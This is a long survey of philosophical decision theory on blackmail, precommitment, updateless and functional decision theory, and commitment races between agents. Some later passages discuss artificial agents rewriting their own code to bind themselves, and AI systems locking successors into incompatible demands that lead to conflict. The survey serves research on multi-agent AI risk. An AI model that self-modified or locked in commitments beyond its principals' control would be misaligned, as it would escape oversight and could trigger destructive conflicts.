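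Parfit answers a very similar revision by returning to the island example. Suppose the threat-ignorer would have died some time ago if she hadn't become one. Her disposition has made her life go better on the whole, even if it now kills her, so on the revised view she should still keep the coconut. Parfit then supposes that a rescue party has landed on the beach, so if she gave in she would lose only one coconut and none of her freedom. It would plainly be rational for her to drop the disposition if she could, and Parfit sees no reason why it should still be rational to act on it.

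Gauthier could say that a disposition justifies an act only while the disposition is still useful to have. That answers the coconut example, but it also excuses anyone who can break a promise quickly and in secret. Gauthier most wanted to defend the rationality of keeping agreements.

### Binding as a separate power

Brams and Kilgour objected that the calculations in Gauthier's 1984 argument make sense only when precommitments ensure that the threat will be carried out. A further mental power, if people have one, could provide that assurance without any outside device.

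In a 2004 paper, Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne used the term "binding" for keeping a costly resolve without outside means. As Schwarz describes it, a person who binds herself turns her later self into an automaton that executes the plan. The later self doesn't deliberate, so it doesn't need a good reason to refuse.

Their argument came from puzzles about infinity. In one, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one by one. She may eat any finite number without penalty, but God will expel her from the garden if she eats infinitely many. Each piece makes her slightly better off whatever she does about the others, so she eats them all and is expelled. Eve chooses correctly about each piece, but she lacks a further ability, which is to hold herself to a stopping point. Schwarz reports that the three concluded an ideally rational agent needs this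 ability, and he has some sympathy with their view.

Schwarz thinks that someone who knows she will face Newcomb's problem should bind herself to take one box, if she can, before the predictor looks at her. She will then take one box without *deciding* to. He is more doubtful about binding oneself for situations that may never arise. In a game he calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon fills the closed box only for people who would take both boxes in the ordinary problem. Everybody takes both boxes in the new game, and a committed one-boxer gets $1,000 while a two-boxer gets $1,001,000. A reader of Schwarz's post objected that people often reward trustworthiness in ordinary life, whereas vengeful demons are rare.

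A blackmail target deciding whether to bind herself to refuse should consider what share of blackmailers check a target's disposition before making a threat. Suppose she will meet one blackmailer, who will publish if she refuses to pay. If he checks first and correctly reads her as a refuser, he won't threaten her, and she loses nothing. If he threatens everyone, she loses 100 by refusing. If she is disposed to pay, she loses 10 to either kind of blackmailer. She should therefore bind herself to refuse only if the chance that he checks and reads her correctly is above 90%.

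Pruss (2015), in *Blackmail, promises and self-punishment*, worries that a target could drop her policy after the threat arrives. He imagines an agent who can lower an outcome's value to her but can never raise it. She lowers the value of paying by more than 90, so she refuses when the letter comes. She could also lower the value of refusing until paying looked better, but that would leave her worse off. This works like the bond in the earlier example, except that there is no bondholder to bribe. Pruss suggests that breaking a commitment makes a person's life go less well in itself, whether or not she feels guilty, which would give real people something like this power. A blackmailer could have it too, and a penalty of slightly more than 1 for dropping the matter would be enough to make him publish.

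Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* surveys arguments that would make such devices unnecessary. It defines resoluteness as a willingness to stick to a plan even when it conflicts with one's present preferences. If rational people can be resolute, only people who are irrationally irresolute need to penalise or remove their other options. Unlike Schwarz's automaton, a resolute person is still choosing. Andreou also suggests that a good way of deliberating may clash with a bad act because we judge the deliberation as a whole and the act at a single moment, and that the clash disappears if we judge both in the same way.

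Her examples mostly concern cooperation and self-control. People saving for retirement would always rather start with the next pay cheque. If they give in every time, they end up with nothing, but if they stick to the plan, they get the retirement they wanted. A target who has already received the blackmail letter gains nothing further from this blackmailer by sticking to a plan to refuse. One could therefore accept resoluteness about savings and reject it about blackmail.

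### Once the letter has arrived

Suppose the target has received the letter, and the blackmailer will send the photographs to the newspapers if she refuses. On Gauthier's 1984 view, if it was rational for her to adopt a policy of refusing, she should now refuse and lose 100, even though the policy's whole purpose was to prevent the letter. Gauthier must also hold that a blackmailer whose threat has failed should publish at a loss, if it was rational for him to adopt a policy of doing so.

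On the 1994 view, a resolve made for this one occasion fails the test. Without it she would have paid and lost 10, so refusing leaves her 90 worse off. A general policy of refusing might pass. If the policy has deterred ten other blackmailers, and she would have lost 10 to each, then without it she would have lost 110 by now, including 10 to the current blackmailer. Losing 100 therefore still leaves her ahead. The blackmailer meets the same standard far more easily, since a single payment of 20 offsets the losses from twenty failed threats.

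Lewis and Parfit can say that she was right to make herself a refuser, but that refusing would now be irrational, so she should pay if she can still bring herself to. Their view implies that a person who reasons well, and hasn't managed to change herself, will get threatening letters that a stubborn person never gets. This doesn't trouble Parfit, who thinks that irrationality is sometimes beneficial and that a good theory should allow for this. Gauthier takes it as a sign that the theory misdescribes rationality.

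A target who has successfully bound herself has no decision left to make. But her resolve has to convince the blackmailer, which may be hard if she thinks that refusing would be irrational. She might do better if she believed, as Gauthier does, that refusing would be rational. Parfit grants that such a belief could be useful but denies that its usefulness counts in favour of its truth. If a demon rewarded people for believing that only people who are called Bertie and wear a pink bow tie act rationally, the belief would benefit them even though it was false.

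## Refusing threats by choosing a policy

Gauthier, Lewis and Parfit all described the target as first acquiring a resolve and later deciding whether to act on it. Since 2009 a group of writers, mostly outside academic philosophy, have argued that she can skip the first step. On their view a rational agent chooses the best policy, a full plan for what to do in every situation she might face, and then follows it. If the blackmailer can tell that her policy is to refuse, he has no reason to threaten her, even though she never bound herself.

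### From timeless to functional decision theory

The idea grew out of discussions on LessWrong, an online forum whose members often mentioned a "timeless decision theory" that Yudkowsky had devised but not published. Dai had little hope of seeing it soon, so *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) proposed an alternative that combined the forum's ideas with some new ones. This alternative became known as updateless decision theory.

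Dai asks the reader to imagine being a computer program that receives all its memories and observations as input and must return an output. Other programs may contain a copy of this one or predict its output by other means. The copies and accurate predictions will match whatever the program returns for a given input, so it should return the output that gives the best result across everything that depends on it. Dai then treats the physical world as one large program with the agent's program running inside it.

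Yudkowsky soon summarized the timeless theory in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009). The short version begins, "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement". Yudkowsky called precommitment an "expensive retreat to second-best", because an agent who needs it is reasoning in a way she would want to change. Yudkowsky's longer paper, *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), extends the causal diagrams used by followers of CDT to also represent computations whose results are correlated.

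The best-known theory of this kind is functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares set out in 2017. They treat a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function that takes in an agent's beliefs, goals and observations and returns an act. A follower of FDT asks what would happen if this function returned a different act, whereas a follower of CDT asks what would happen if her body did something different. The follower of FDT also assumes that if the function returned a different act, a good predictor of it would have predicted differently. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to precommit to an act, it is rational to behave predictably as though one had. This is close to Gauthier's 1984 principle, except that their agent doesn't have to adopt anything in advance.

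### Acting on starting beliefs

An agent is updateless if she follows the policy that looked best from her starting beliefs, even after learning which situation she is in. Suppose P(*w*) is the probability she first gave to *w*, one of the ways the world might be, and U(*w*, *π*) is the value to her of what would happen in *w* if her policy were *π*. She adopts the policy *π* with the largest sum of P(*w*) × U(*w*, *π*) over all the possibilities, and responds to each observation as that policy prescribes. Followers of CDT and EDT instead drop the possibilities that an observation rules out and choose again based on those that remain.

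Usually this makes no difference, since her policy can include taking an umbrella if she sees rain. It matters when how somebody treats her in one situation depends on what she would do in another. Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* is the standard example. An honest stranger who can predict her perfectly tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks her for $100. If it lands heads, he rewards her only if she would have paid him after tails. Nesov's reward was $10,000, but the example also works with $1,000.

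| Policy | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay after tails | $1,000 | −$100 | $450 |
| Refuse after tails | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Once an agent has seen tails, paying costs her $100 and brings her nothing. Followers of CDT and EDT both keep their money, although before the toss both would have committed to paying. An updateless agent pays because, even though she knows the coin landed tails, she still judges the policy of paying by its average payoff of $450.

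The stranger needn't be a perfect predictor. If he predicts either policy correctly with probability *p*, paying is worth 500*p* − 50 on average and refusing is worth 500(1 − *p*). Paying is therefore the better policy if he is right more than 55% of the time.

For a blackmail target, opening the letter is like seeing the coin land tails. She learns that she is in the bad case, and if she decides afresh at that point, she pays. An updateless target still takes into account the cases in which no letter came because she would have refused. She is also better placed than someone facing the coin, because her policy affects whether a perceptive blackmailer writes to her, while no policy affects how the coin lands.

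### Mechanical blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares apply FDT to a case of blackmail with an automated threat. The blackmailer has information that incriminates both him and his target, and publishing it would cost each of them $1,000,000. He also has a computer program that, once started, will publish the information unless she sends him $1,000 within 24 hours. He can't stop the program after he starts it. He can predict her perfectly, and he starts the program only if he expects her to pay.

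Once the letter has arrived, followers of CDT and EDT both pay, as they would in the game with the photographs. The program is already running, so refusing would both cause and be evidence of a loss of $1,000,000 instead of $1,000. The blackmailer started the program because he could foresee that they would pay. Either follower would have spent money beforehand on a way to bind herself to refuse.

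A follower of FDT compares two possibilities. In one, her decision function returns "pay" when she has a letter, so the blackmailer predicts payment and she loses $1,000. In the other, it returns "refuse", so he predicts refusal and doesn't run the program, and she loses nothing. She therefore refuses, and would do so even after getting a letter, though she never gets one if his predictions are always right.

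Yudkowsky and Soares then let the blackmailer make mistakes. If there is a 0.09% chance that he wrongly expects a refuser to pay, refusing costs $900 on average, which is still less than the $1,000 cost of paying. In a group of 10,000 targets who would pay, all get letters, and they lose $10 million in total. In a group of 10,000 who would refuse, nine get letters, and they lose $9 million in total. If those nine follow FDT, each refuses even though she knows that the blackmailer wrongly expected her to pay.

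With an error rate of 0.11%, refusing would cost $1,100 on average, and a follower of FDT would pay. (The paper prints this rate as 0.011%, which must be a slip, since refusing would then cost only $110.)

A follower of FDT therefore refuses threats only if a policy of refusing reduces the chance of being threatened by enough. Suppose a payer gets a threat with probability *r* and a refuser gets one with probability *e*. Refusing is the better policy only if *e*/*r* is less than the payment divided by the harm. In the game with the photographs, refusing must therefore make a threat less than a tenth as likely, which matches the 90% threshold for a target deciding whether to bind herself. An unconditional blackmailer threatens payers and refusers equally often, so a follower of FDT pays him.

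The example is unusually favorable to the target in one way, because publication would also cost the blackmailer $1,000,000. He has to be about 99.9% sure of payment for starting the program to be worthwhile, so even a slight suspicion that she is stubborn should deter him. The man with the photographs risks far less, so he is much harder to deter.

Blackmailers can use the same reasoning, just as they could use Gauthier's. If enough targets give in because they expect the man with the photographs to publish, his best policy is to carry out the few threats that fail. Mechanical blackmail leaves this problem out because the program publishes the photographs for him.

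### A letter that threatens nobody

Followers of EDT have a further weakness that someone can exploit by letter without making a threat. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an artificial agent that trades shares and assigns a 0.4% chance to a company scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether there is a scandal. He also predicts, without error, whether the agent would send him $100 million if he sent it a certain message asking for the money.

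The sender messages the agent only if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. The message includes this rule.

Once the message has arrived, paying would prove that there is no scandal, and refusing would prove that there is one. An agent following EDT would rather lose $100 million than $150 million, so it pays. An agent following CDT refuses because paying does nothing to prevent a scandal.

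Choosing a policy also gives the right answer. An agent with a policy of paying loses $100 million in the 99.6% of cases without a scandal and $150 million in the other 0.4%, an average of $100.2 million. An agent with a policy of refusing loses $150 million in the 0.4% of cases with a scandal and nothing otherwise, an average of $0.6 million.

### Retro blackmail

In mechanical blackmail, a CDT agent could get the same protection as an FDT agent by binding herself early enough. Soares and Fallenstein constructed a case in which a CDT agent would turn down the chance to bind herself.

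The share-trading agent now faces a researcher with a computer virus that would cost each of them $150 million. Once he releases it, only a $100 million payment from the agent will deactivate it, and he will release it only if he is confident the agent will pay. He predicts whether it will pay by studying a copy of its *original* source code. After he takes the copy, but before he decides, the agent can rewrite itself to refuse. He knows this, so he must also predict whether the agent will rewrite itself.

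An agent following CDT assumes that nothing it does now can affect what the researcher concludes from the old code, so it sees the following choice.

| Agent's loss | Researcher predicts that it will bind itself | Researcher predicts that it won't |
|---|---|---|
| Agent binds itself to refuse | $0 | $150 million |
| Agent doesn't bind itself | $0 | $100 million |

In this table, binding itself never helps the agent and may cost it an extra $50 million. Soares and Fallenstein think such an agent might even pay $49 million to stop someone else from binding it. The researcher can work this out from the source code, so he releases the virus and collects his $100 million. The result is the same if the agent gets the chance to bind itself before he obtains the code, as long as he reads the original version.

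An agent that takes logical dependence into account sees only the top left and bottom right cells of the table as possible. The researcher predicted how the original code would answer the same question the agent is now answering, so the predicted and actual answers will match. If the agent binds itself, the researcher will have predicted that, and the agent loses nothing.

Choosing a policy isn't enough to get this result. An agent could compare whole policies and still assume that the researcher's prediction would stay the same whichever it chose. Soares and Fallenstein therefore separate two ideas in Dai's theory. The first is choosing a policy without updating on observations, which they trace to Gauthier's 1994 paper. The second is treating the choice as settling the result of every computation bound to match it.

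The nearest human case might be a blackmailer who knew his target at school and uses his memories of her to decide whether to send a threat. A vow she makes now to refuse threats can't change those memories. But if he knew her well enough then to foresee the vow, the logical argument applies to her too. Very few people are that predictable, whereas a programmer can easily keep old versions of a program.

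### Schwarz's objection

Schwarz published his objections to functional decision theory (FDT) in *On Functional Decision Theory*, after reviewing Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal. He imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer predicts people extremely reliably, though not infallibly, and the target is certain she will never be in a similar situation again. A follower of FDT refuses, because someone who refuses would probably not have received the threat. Schwarz calls this "insane" because she has already received the threat and nothing she does now can change that.

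If we value ruin at $1,000,000, a follower of FDT refuses to pay $1 only if the blackmailer mistakes fewer than one refuser in a million for a payer. No human blackmailer is that accurate, so in practice the follower would pay. That makes the theory less alarming, but it doesn't answer Schwarz's objection that how an agent came to be in a situation is generally irrelevant to what she should do in it.

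Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. Yudkowsky and Soares argue mainly that followers of FDT get more of what they want. Schwarz replies that this depends on how we count. Yudkowsky and Soares compare all 10,000 refusers with all 10,000 payers, and the refusers come out $1 million ahead. Schwarz looks only at the nine refusers who received letters, each of whom would save $999,000 by paying.

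Schwarz grants that the first comparison makes sense for an engineer who wants to build an agent that does well over its lifetime. He also allows that purely selfish agents might do better under FDT in a world like ours. But in his view, an agent can be well designed without each of its acts being right. When a reader objected that FDT does badly less often than it does well, Schwarz agreed about the average. But he preferred to test a theory across many decision problems, regardless of how they came about, and said he couldn't prove that his test was the better one.

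An engineer would also have to consider what situations the agent might face. If someone gave terrible options to followers of FDT and excellent ones to followers of CDT, it would be foolish to build a follower of FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such cases as unfair. They count a problem as fair if the outcome depends only on what the agent does in that problem, not on how she decides, and they know of no fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival theory. Schwarz answers that defenders of CDT would call Newcomb's problem unfair too, since the result depends on what is already in the closed box. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no formal definition of fairness.

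Some defenders of FDT also reply to Schwarz that the person reading the letter might exist only in the blackmailer's prediction, in which case her refusal would stop him from sending a real one. Soares and Fallenstein describe an updateless agent as acting, in a sense, as if it couldn't tell whether it was seeing a real virus or was part of a prediction. Schwarz says that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. The defenders' reply has some force if the blackmailer predicts by running a detailed simulation, because the simulated target would have the same evidence as the real one. It has much less if he simply knows her well, because then there is no simulated target she could be.

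Schwarz would rather change what the agent wants than adopt a new decision theory. A follower of CDT who is proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in will refuse, and blackmailers will leave her alone. She would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such situations practically never arise. Pride works much like the anger that protects a hot-tempered seller. However, it is less selective than a policy, because a proud target also refuses an unconditional blackmailer, who would have threatened her however she responded, whereas a follower of FDT pays him.

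### Supposing that the function had another output

To follow FDT, the target has to work out what the blackmailer would have done if her decision function had returned something else. But a function has only one output for a given input, so if hers returns "refuse", supposing that it returns "pay" means supposing something mathematically impossible, like 2 + 2 = 5.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider the lack of a good account of such suppositions to be FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. Their formal version needs a diagram of everything that depends on the function's output, and they assume that the agent has one. They say the theory's largest open problem is perhaps how to derive such a diagram from observation. They think the difficulty is technical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory. A target also only has to judge how one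 predictor would have responded, which is a narrower question, and people often have some idea of the answer.

Schwarz is less optimistic, because when mathematicians suppose something false in order to refute it, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. By that standard, if FDT returned a different answer in Newcomb's problem, the closed box would be empty and would also contain $1,000,000 and a round square. He suggests that the target could instead suppose that she is the kind of person who pays, which is an ordinary possibility because such people exist.

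This would also limit how much the target has to imagine changing. If FDT gave a different answer, everyone who had ever followed it in the same situation would have acted differently. Schwarz imagines a man who knows that having children would make him miserable but believes his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably never have been born. He would rather be miserable than not exist, so if he follows FDT, he has children. A follower of CDT in his position stays childless and is happier. A reader of Schwarz's post objected that the story needs an endless line of ancestors who reasoned this way, since the first would have had no such reason to have children. But the story needs only a significant chance that the father followed FDT, and an earlier ancestor could have had children for other reasons.

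Blackmail rarely requires anything this exotic. The practical difficulty is estimating how closely the blackmailer's prediction follows the target's real decision. In mechanical blackmail, the figure of 0.09% is stipulated. A real target would have to guess, and with the same sums at stake, her decision would reverse if the figure were 0.11% instead.

### Commitment theory

A 2026 proposal called "commitment theory" would avoid much of this dispute. Both sides agree that a target should bind herself in advance to refuse if she can. She can't foresee every situation in which binding herself would have helped, so the proposal is that she commit now to always doing what it would have been good to have precommitted to. She will then act much as a follower of FDT would. Like Lewis and Parfit, she can judge the commitment and the refusal separately, so she needn't dispute Schwarz's view that refusing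 is irrational once she has the letter. Decision theory would then deal with which choices are rational, and commitment theory with how people should bind their later selves to act irrationally.

The philosopher Will MacAskill devised a case that shows what such a commitment could demand. In one version, the last person in the universe has to take one of two transparent boxes. The right-hand box contains a glitter bomb that will take hours to clean up, and the left-hand box contains a real bomb that will burn her to death. A predictor, now long dead, put the real bomb there only if he expected her to take the right-hand box, and he makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. A follower of FDT takes the left-hand box and dies. Many people regard this as a decisive objection to the theory. On the commitment reading, she was extremely unlucky, having accepted a tiny risk of a dreadful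 death to be almost certain of avoiding the cleaning.

It is unclear whether anyone could keep such a commitment. A person who thinks that taking the left-hand box would be irrational has the same problem as Kavka's leader, who can't sincerely intend to do what he sees no reason to do. Supporters of the proposal compare the commitment to deciding at night to get up early, which often works even though the person doesn't feel like it in the morning. But getting up early is a much smaller sacrifice than burning to death, and the person usually still has a reason to do it when morning comes.

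Like any other act of binding, the general commitment cannot affect predictions based on what she was like before she made it. Supporters answer that hardly anyone has ever predicted a person in enough detail for this to matter. That answer is reasonable for people, but less so for the share-trading agent, because a researcher has its original code.

The blackmailer can make the general commitment too. Which precommitment would have been good for him depends on whether his target adjusts to him or he adjusts to her. In 2009, Yudkowsky listed the question of who acts first among the open problems of timeless decision theory.

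## The case that early commitment sets off a race

A newly elected mayor has many dark secrets, and several people plan to blackmail her. She lives in a world where nobody can break a hypnotic suggestion, so she has a hypnotist make her unable to give in to blackmail, and she streams the session live. Any blackmailer who cares about profit now leaves her alone.

The treatment works so well that every new mayor has it on the first day in office. Then the local crime boss knows a great deal about a candidate who wins. On election night he sends her a video of his own session, in which the hypnotist commits him to blackmailing her whether or not she has had the treatment. If the payoffs are the same as in the game with the photographs, the treatment would now guarantee her a loss of 100, so she does better to skip it and pay 10.

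The boss won only because he got to the hypnotist first. The next candidate could go before the election, and the next boss could go before anyone had announced a candidacy. A mayor can commit to refusing by choosing a policy, without a hypnotist, but the boss can commit that way too.

### The same game one level up

A commitment to refuse and a commitment to threaten have the same logical form, since each binds a player to act a certain way whatever the other has decided. A blackmailer, for example, can either threaten everyone or first check who would pay and threaten only them. His target can either refuse every blackmailer or pay only those who would have threatened her whether or not she would pay.

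| Target's payoff, blackmailer's payoff | Target yields only to unconditional blackmailers | Target refuses everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmailer threatens everyone | −10, 20 | −100, −1 |
| Blackmailer threatens only those who would pay him | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

These payoffs are the same as in the original blackmail game, so letting the players choose commitments instead of acts has not changed the problem they face. She still yields if she learns his choice before making her own, and he still leaves her alone if he learns hers first.

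### How responsive agents end up racing

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo argues that responsive agents are generally prone to such races. A responsive agent gives in to any credible commitment she has learned of, so someone who commits before learning her plans can steer her, and she can't steer him. Both can see this, so each wants to commit before finding out what the other has done. But an agent who commits earlier has had less time to think and knows less about the other side, and if both hurry, neither commitment takes account of the other.

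As with logical priority, who was first depends on how much each agent had learned about the other when it committed, not on clock time. If the boss went to the hypnotist in March without knowing that the mayor had gone in January, her two-month lead did not deter him.

Everyone would gain if they all waited until they understood the situation better. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either letting a pot grow or stopping the game and taking the larger share. Both do well if the pot grows for a long time, but each wants to stop the game just before the other does.

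Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents may not avoid the disaster, because they face pressure to commit before they are wise enough to foresee it and make a better commitment. One reader objected that an agent gives up a lot by binding itself when the future is uncertain, so a sensible agent would rarely do it. Kokotajlo agreed that agents must balance the risk of committing too early against the risk of committing too late, but he claims that the race leads each of them to commit sooner than they would all choose if they could coordinate.

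Good intentions don't prevent the problem. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two agents bind themselves to punish bullies but disagree about which demands count as bullying. The first uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The second uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose they have 100 units to divide, and the first agent has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives each agent 50, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the first about 33 and the second about 67. Each agent regards the other's demand as bullying, so their commitments to punish it lead them to war.

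The power to commit can make conflict worse, although it is usually seen as a cure. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) reports wide agreement that conflict often arises because the parties can't credibly commit to a peaceful agreement. The power to commit solves that problem. But the paper also notes that there may be several rational ways to divide a resource, and that the parties may fight if they make inconsistent demands, which commitment can make harder to resolve. Suppose two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource, and each needs some time to verify what the other has locked in. Both may commit before either has checked, leaving their successors bound to incompatible demands.

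People seldom fight in quite this way, perhaps partly because they are bad at binding themselves. Kokotajlo has a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. He asks us to imagine what would have happened if she could have bound herself to carry out the threat. He worries mainly about artificial agents, which might be able to bind themselves by altering their own code.

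### How many people have to be firm

In the mayor's problem, suppose a share *p* of blackmailers threaten everyone, while the rest check first and never misread a target. A target who refuses everyone loses 100*p* on average for each blackmailer she meets, while one who always pays loses 10. Refusing is therefore better only when *p* is below 0.1, which matches the earlier 90% threshold. If one blackmailer in twenty threatens everyone, she loses 5 on average by refusing, but if one in five does, she loses 20 and would have done better to pay them all.

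She can do better than either if she can tell the two kinds of blackmailer apart and pays only the unconditional ones, as a follower of functional decision theory does. She then loses 10*p*, or 0.5 if one in twenty blackmailers is unconditional. But this policy gives a blackmailer a good reason to become unconditional.

Suppose a share *f* of targets are firm, meaning they refuse everyone, and the others yield only to unconditional blackmailers. A blackmailer who checks first earns nothing from either group. One who threatens everyone faces the same odds as a blackmailer who is unsure about a single target, so he profits on average as long as fewer than 20/21 of targets are firm. If 19 out of 20 are firm, he still gains an average of 0.05 per threat.

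Raising his loss from 1 to 20 again lowers the threshold to one half, which protects targets even when many of them are weak.

Some people may be willing to pay any blackmailer. They make blackmail more profitable, but they give nobody a reason to become unconditional, because a blackmailer who checks first can already collect from them. Compared with checking first, threatening everyone gains a blackmailer 20 for each target who yields only to unconditional blackmailers and loses him 1 for each firm target, so he breaks even when there are twenty firm targets for every one who yields only to unconditional blackmailers.

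A target who meets an unconditional blackmailer would rather lose 10 than 100, but yielding harms other targets by making unconditional threats more profitable. Targets who refuse take the larger loss and protect the others. If their refusals leave no unconditional blackmailers, a target does no better by being firm than by being willing to yield to such blackmailers. Nothing then stops targets from drifting towards the softer policy until threatening everyone becomes profitable again.

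### Learning and keeping one's influence

A driver in Chicken can be sure of not crashing if she plans to watch her opponent and drive on only if he swerves. But if he learns of her plan, he will drive on, even if he had been too nervous to do so before, because he knows this will make her swerve.

A bargainer faces a trade-off between learning about her opponent and keeping some influence over him, because she may end up adjusting to what she learns. This applies even if she never observes him and only works out from his incentives what he will probably do. She may therefore decide to commit at once, while she has only a vague idea of him, and hope that he notices the commitment.

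If she learns everything and decides afterwards which facts to use, he can still influence that decision unless she makes it without using what she has learned about his plans.

One of Kokotajlo's readers suggested putting on a blindfold. A driver who can't see whether her opponent has thrown out his steering wheel has no reason to give way on that account, and if both drivers wear blindfolds, neither gains by removing the wheel. Kokotajlo replied that a blindfold is much like a commitment. The driver has bound herself to act on what she already believed, and her opponent can still see her, so each driver has a reason to put on a blindfold before the other commits.

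In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, Demski (2019) argues that when two updateless agents meet, each wants to announce its rules first but also wants to know how others will react to them. Neither can study the others freely without losing the chance to go first, so the result is "a race to make the most uninformed decision". Racing also leaves the agents less time to think, although choosing a whole policy takes more thought than choosing an act. Demski compares this to coordinating by writing decisions on slips of paper with no peeking. Schelling's bargainers do something similar when they sign binding letters before opening their mail.

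Yudkowsky disputes this picture of an agent who fears information. He thinks an updateless agent can learn anything she likes, because she responds to it as her past self would have wanted. Knowledge should harm her only if someone sets out to punish her for having it.

DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, accepts part of this. An agent whose only mistake was to overlook another reasonable way of dividing things could avoid it by being updateless in a flexible way. But two updateless agents who both refuse to let the other's demand affect their own are again playing Chicken with simultaneous moves. Each has a reason to drive on if she initially thought the other would probably swerve.

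With the payoffs used earlier for Chicken, driving on is the better choice whenever the chance that the other driver will also drive on is below one in five. Suppose both drivers initially put that chance at one in ten. Driving on then has an expected payoff of 0.4, and swerving has one of −0.1. Both act on their initial estimates and drive on, so both get −5. Each calculated correctly but was wrong about the other driver, and each had a reason not to find out what the other would do.

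Dai, whose 2009 proposal became updateless decision theory, now counts this race among the theory's unsolved problems. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), he writes that the race extends into logical time. The most obvious remedy is to be updateless about the results of one's own reasoning as well as one's observations, but he writes that it isn't clear how to make this work.

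### Would a sane agent give in?

In the comments on Kokotajlo's post, Yudkowsky argued that commitment races happen only between agents who behave like idiots when they meet someone who appears committed. He would reject an unfair demand in the ultimatum game just often enough that it earned no more on average than a fair one, however early the other player committed to it. He was particularly suspicious of any reasoning that implies the agent with less computing power should win.

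Kokotajlo mostly agreed, since an agent who reasons like this isn't responsive in his sense, but he worried that people might build the responsive kind anyway. Dai wasn't sure a good solution existed even in theory. He had been thinking about the problem on and off since 2009, and everyone who worked on it seemed to get stuck in roughly the same place. He could see what Yudkowsky would do in one game but didn't know how to turn it into a decision theory, even informally. He thought the answer might just be a messy mixture of racing and trading, with everyone being as clever as they could. Yudkowsky then acknowledged a basic structural issue he didn't know how to resolve either. He had meant to describe what a solution would have to look like.

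DiGiovanni objects that insisting on a fair share works only if the other side adjusts to it. Someone who adopts this policy won't adjust to anybody, because she doesn't want to be exploited, and her opponent may have reasoned the same way. She expects him to see that she rejects high demands and to lower his, but he may have committed himself to a high demand, expecting her to see that and accept it. DiGiovanni doesn't think such clashes will be common, and he expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict on the whole, but he objects to treating this as guaranteed.

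The choice of game also matters more than this exchange suggests. When a proposer demands 9 out of 10, a responder who rejects the demand loses 1 and the proposer loses 9, so it's fairly easy to imagine the responder rejecting it to punish the proposer. In the blackmail game, refusing leaves the target 90 worse off than paying would, and the blackmailer 21 worse off. A habit of rejecting bad deals therefore loses the target far more, and an opponent who bets that the target won't keep it up is more likely to be right.

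### What might favour the refuser

If the two kinds of commitment were alike in every way, we would expect extortion to succeed about as often as refusal, or else we would expect a lot of destructive conflict. People in this debate have suggested several differences that might favor one kind over the other.

One reason to expect that aggressive demands won't be the norm, according to DiGiovanni, is that fair demands are acceptable to more partners. Someone who insists on 60% of a pie can deal only with people who will accept 40%, and she gets nothing when she meets someone who makes the same demand. Ellingsen (1997), in *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior*, modelled a population containing "obstinate" agents, whose demands don't depend on the opponent, and "sophisticated" agents, who adapt to what they expect the opponent to do. When the size of the pie is certain, evolution favours obstinate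 agents who insist on at least half, and everyone ends up splitting the pie equally.

This result favors people who refuse to be pushed around. The outcome is worse when the environment is noisy enough for sophisticated agents to survive as well. In Ellingsen's 1995 working paper on the same model, their flexibility attracts greedy opponents, and some bargains end in conflict. The result also depends on the parties having something to divide. Blackmail has no equal split, and a blackmailer who threatens every target doesn't lose out by meeting other blackmailers, because he doesn't threaten them.

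Kokotajlo was optimistic partly because a bully who expects to meet many people with defences against threats will expect his threats to waste resources and start fights, and perhaps to make others gang up on him. The figures above support this argument only if a blackmailer loses a lot when a threat fails. One who loses 1 still gains on average when nineteen targets in twenty are firm, whereas one who loses 20 loses on average when eleven are. Much therefore depends on whether third parties notice the threat and care enough to punish the blackmailer. Some blackmailers may also have so little to lose that punishment hardly matters to them. Nobody can exploit an agent who never gives in, since exploitation requires the exploiter to gain, but Kokotajlo accepts that these blackmailers can still hurt her a great deal.

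Kokotajlo also doubts that many real agents start out purely responsive. People inherit anger and a sense of fairness, and they learn oaths and customs that have helped earlier generations get along. An agent who understands the race also has a reason to stop being responsive. This seems right, but a blackmailer would have the same reason to become unconditional. Dai thought Kokotajlo gave people too much credit, since they give in to unsupported threats of hell and their governments negotiate with terrorists fairly often.

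Kokotajlo answered that most people would probably pay to free a kidnapped relative, but governments suppress kidnapping enough that it isn't a major problem in most countries. This is a fair point about how societies cope with extortion, but it doesn't show that refusal has an advantage over threats, since the families in his example would pay.

DiGiovanni disputes some people's hope that sufficiently capable agents will all reason alike, so that each could make a fair demand and be confident that the others were doing so too. DiGiovanni argues that agents can share a decision theory and still differ in how they model a situation or which evidence they notice. The best way to bargain also depends on whom one bargains with, so agents that did well among different opponents may have learned different lessons. Demski has a similar doubt about asking everyone to choose from behind a veil of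 ignorance, as if they didn't know who they would be. They would all need to construct the same veil, but having set aside what they know, they would struggle to guess how others were constructing theirs.

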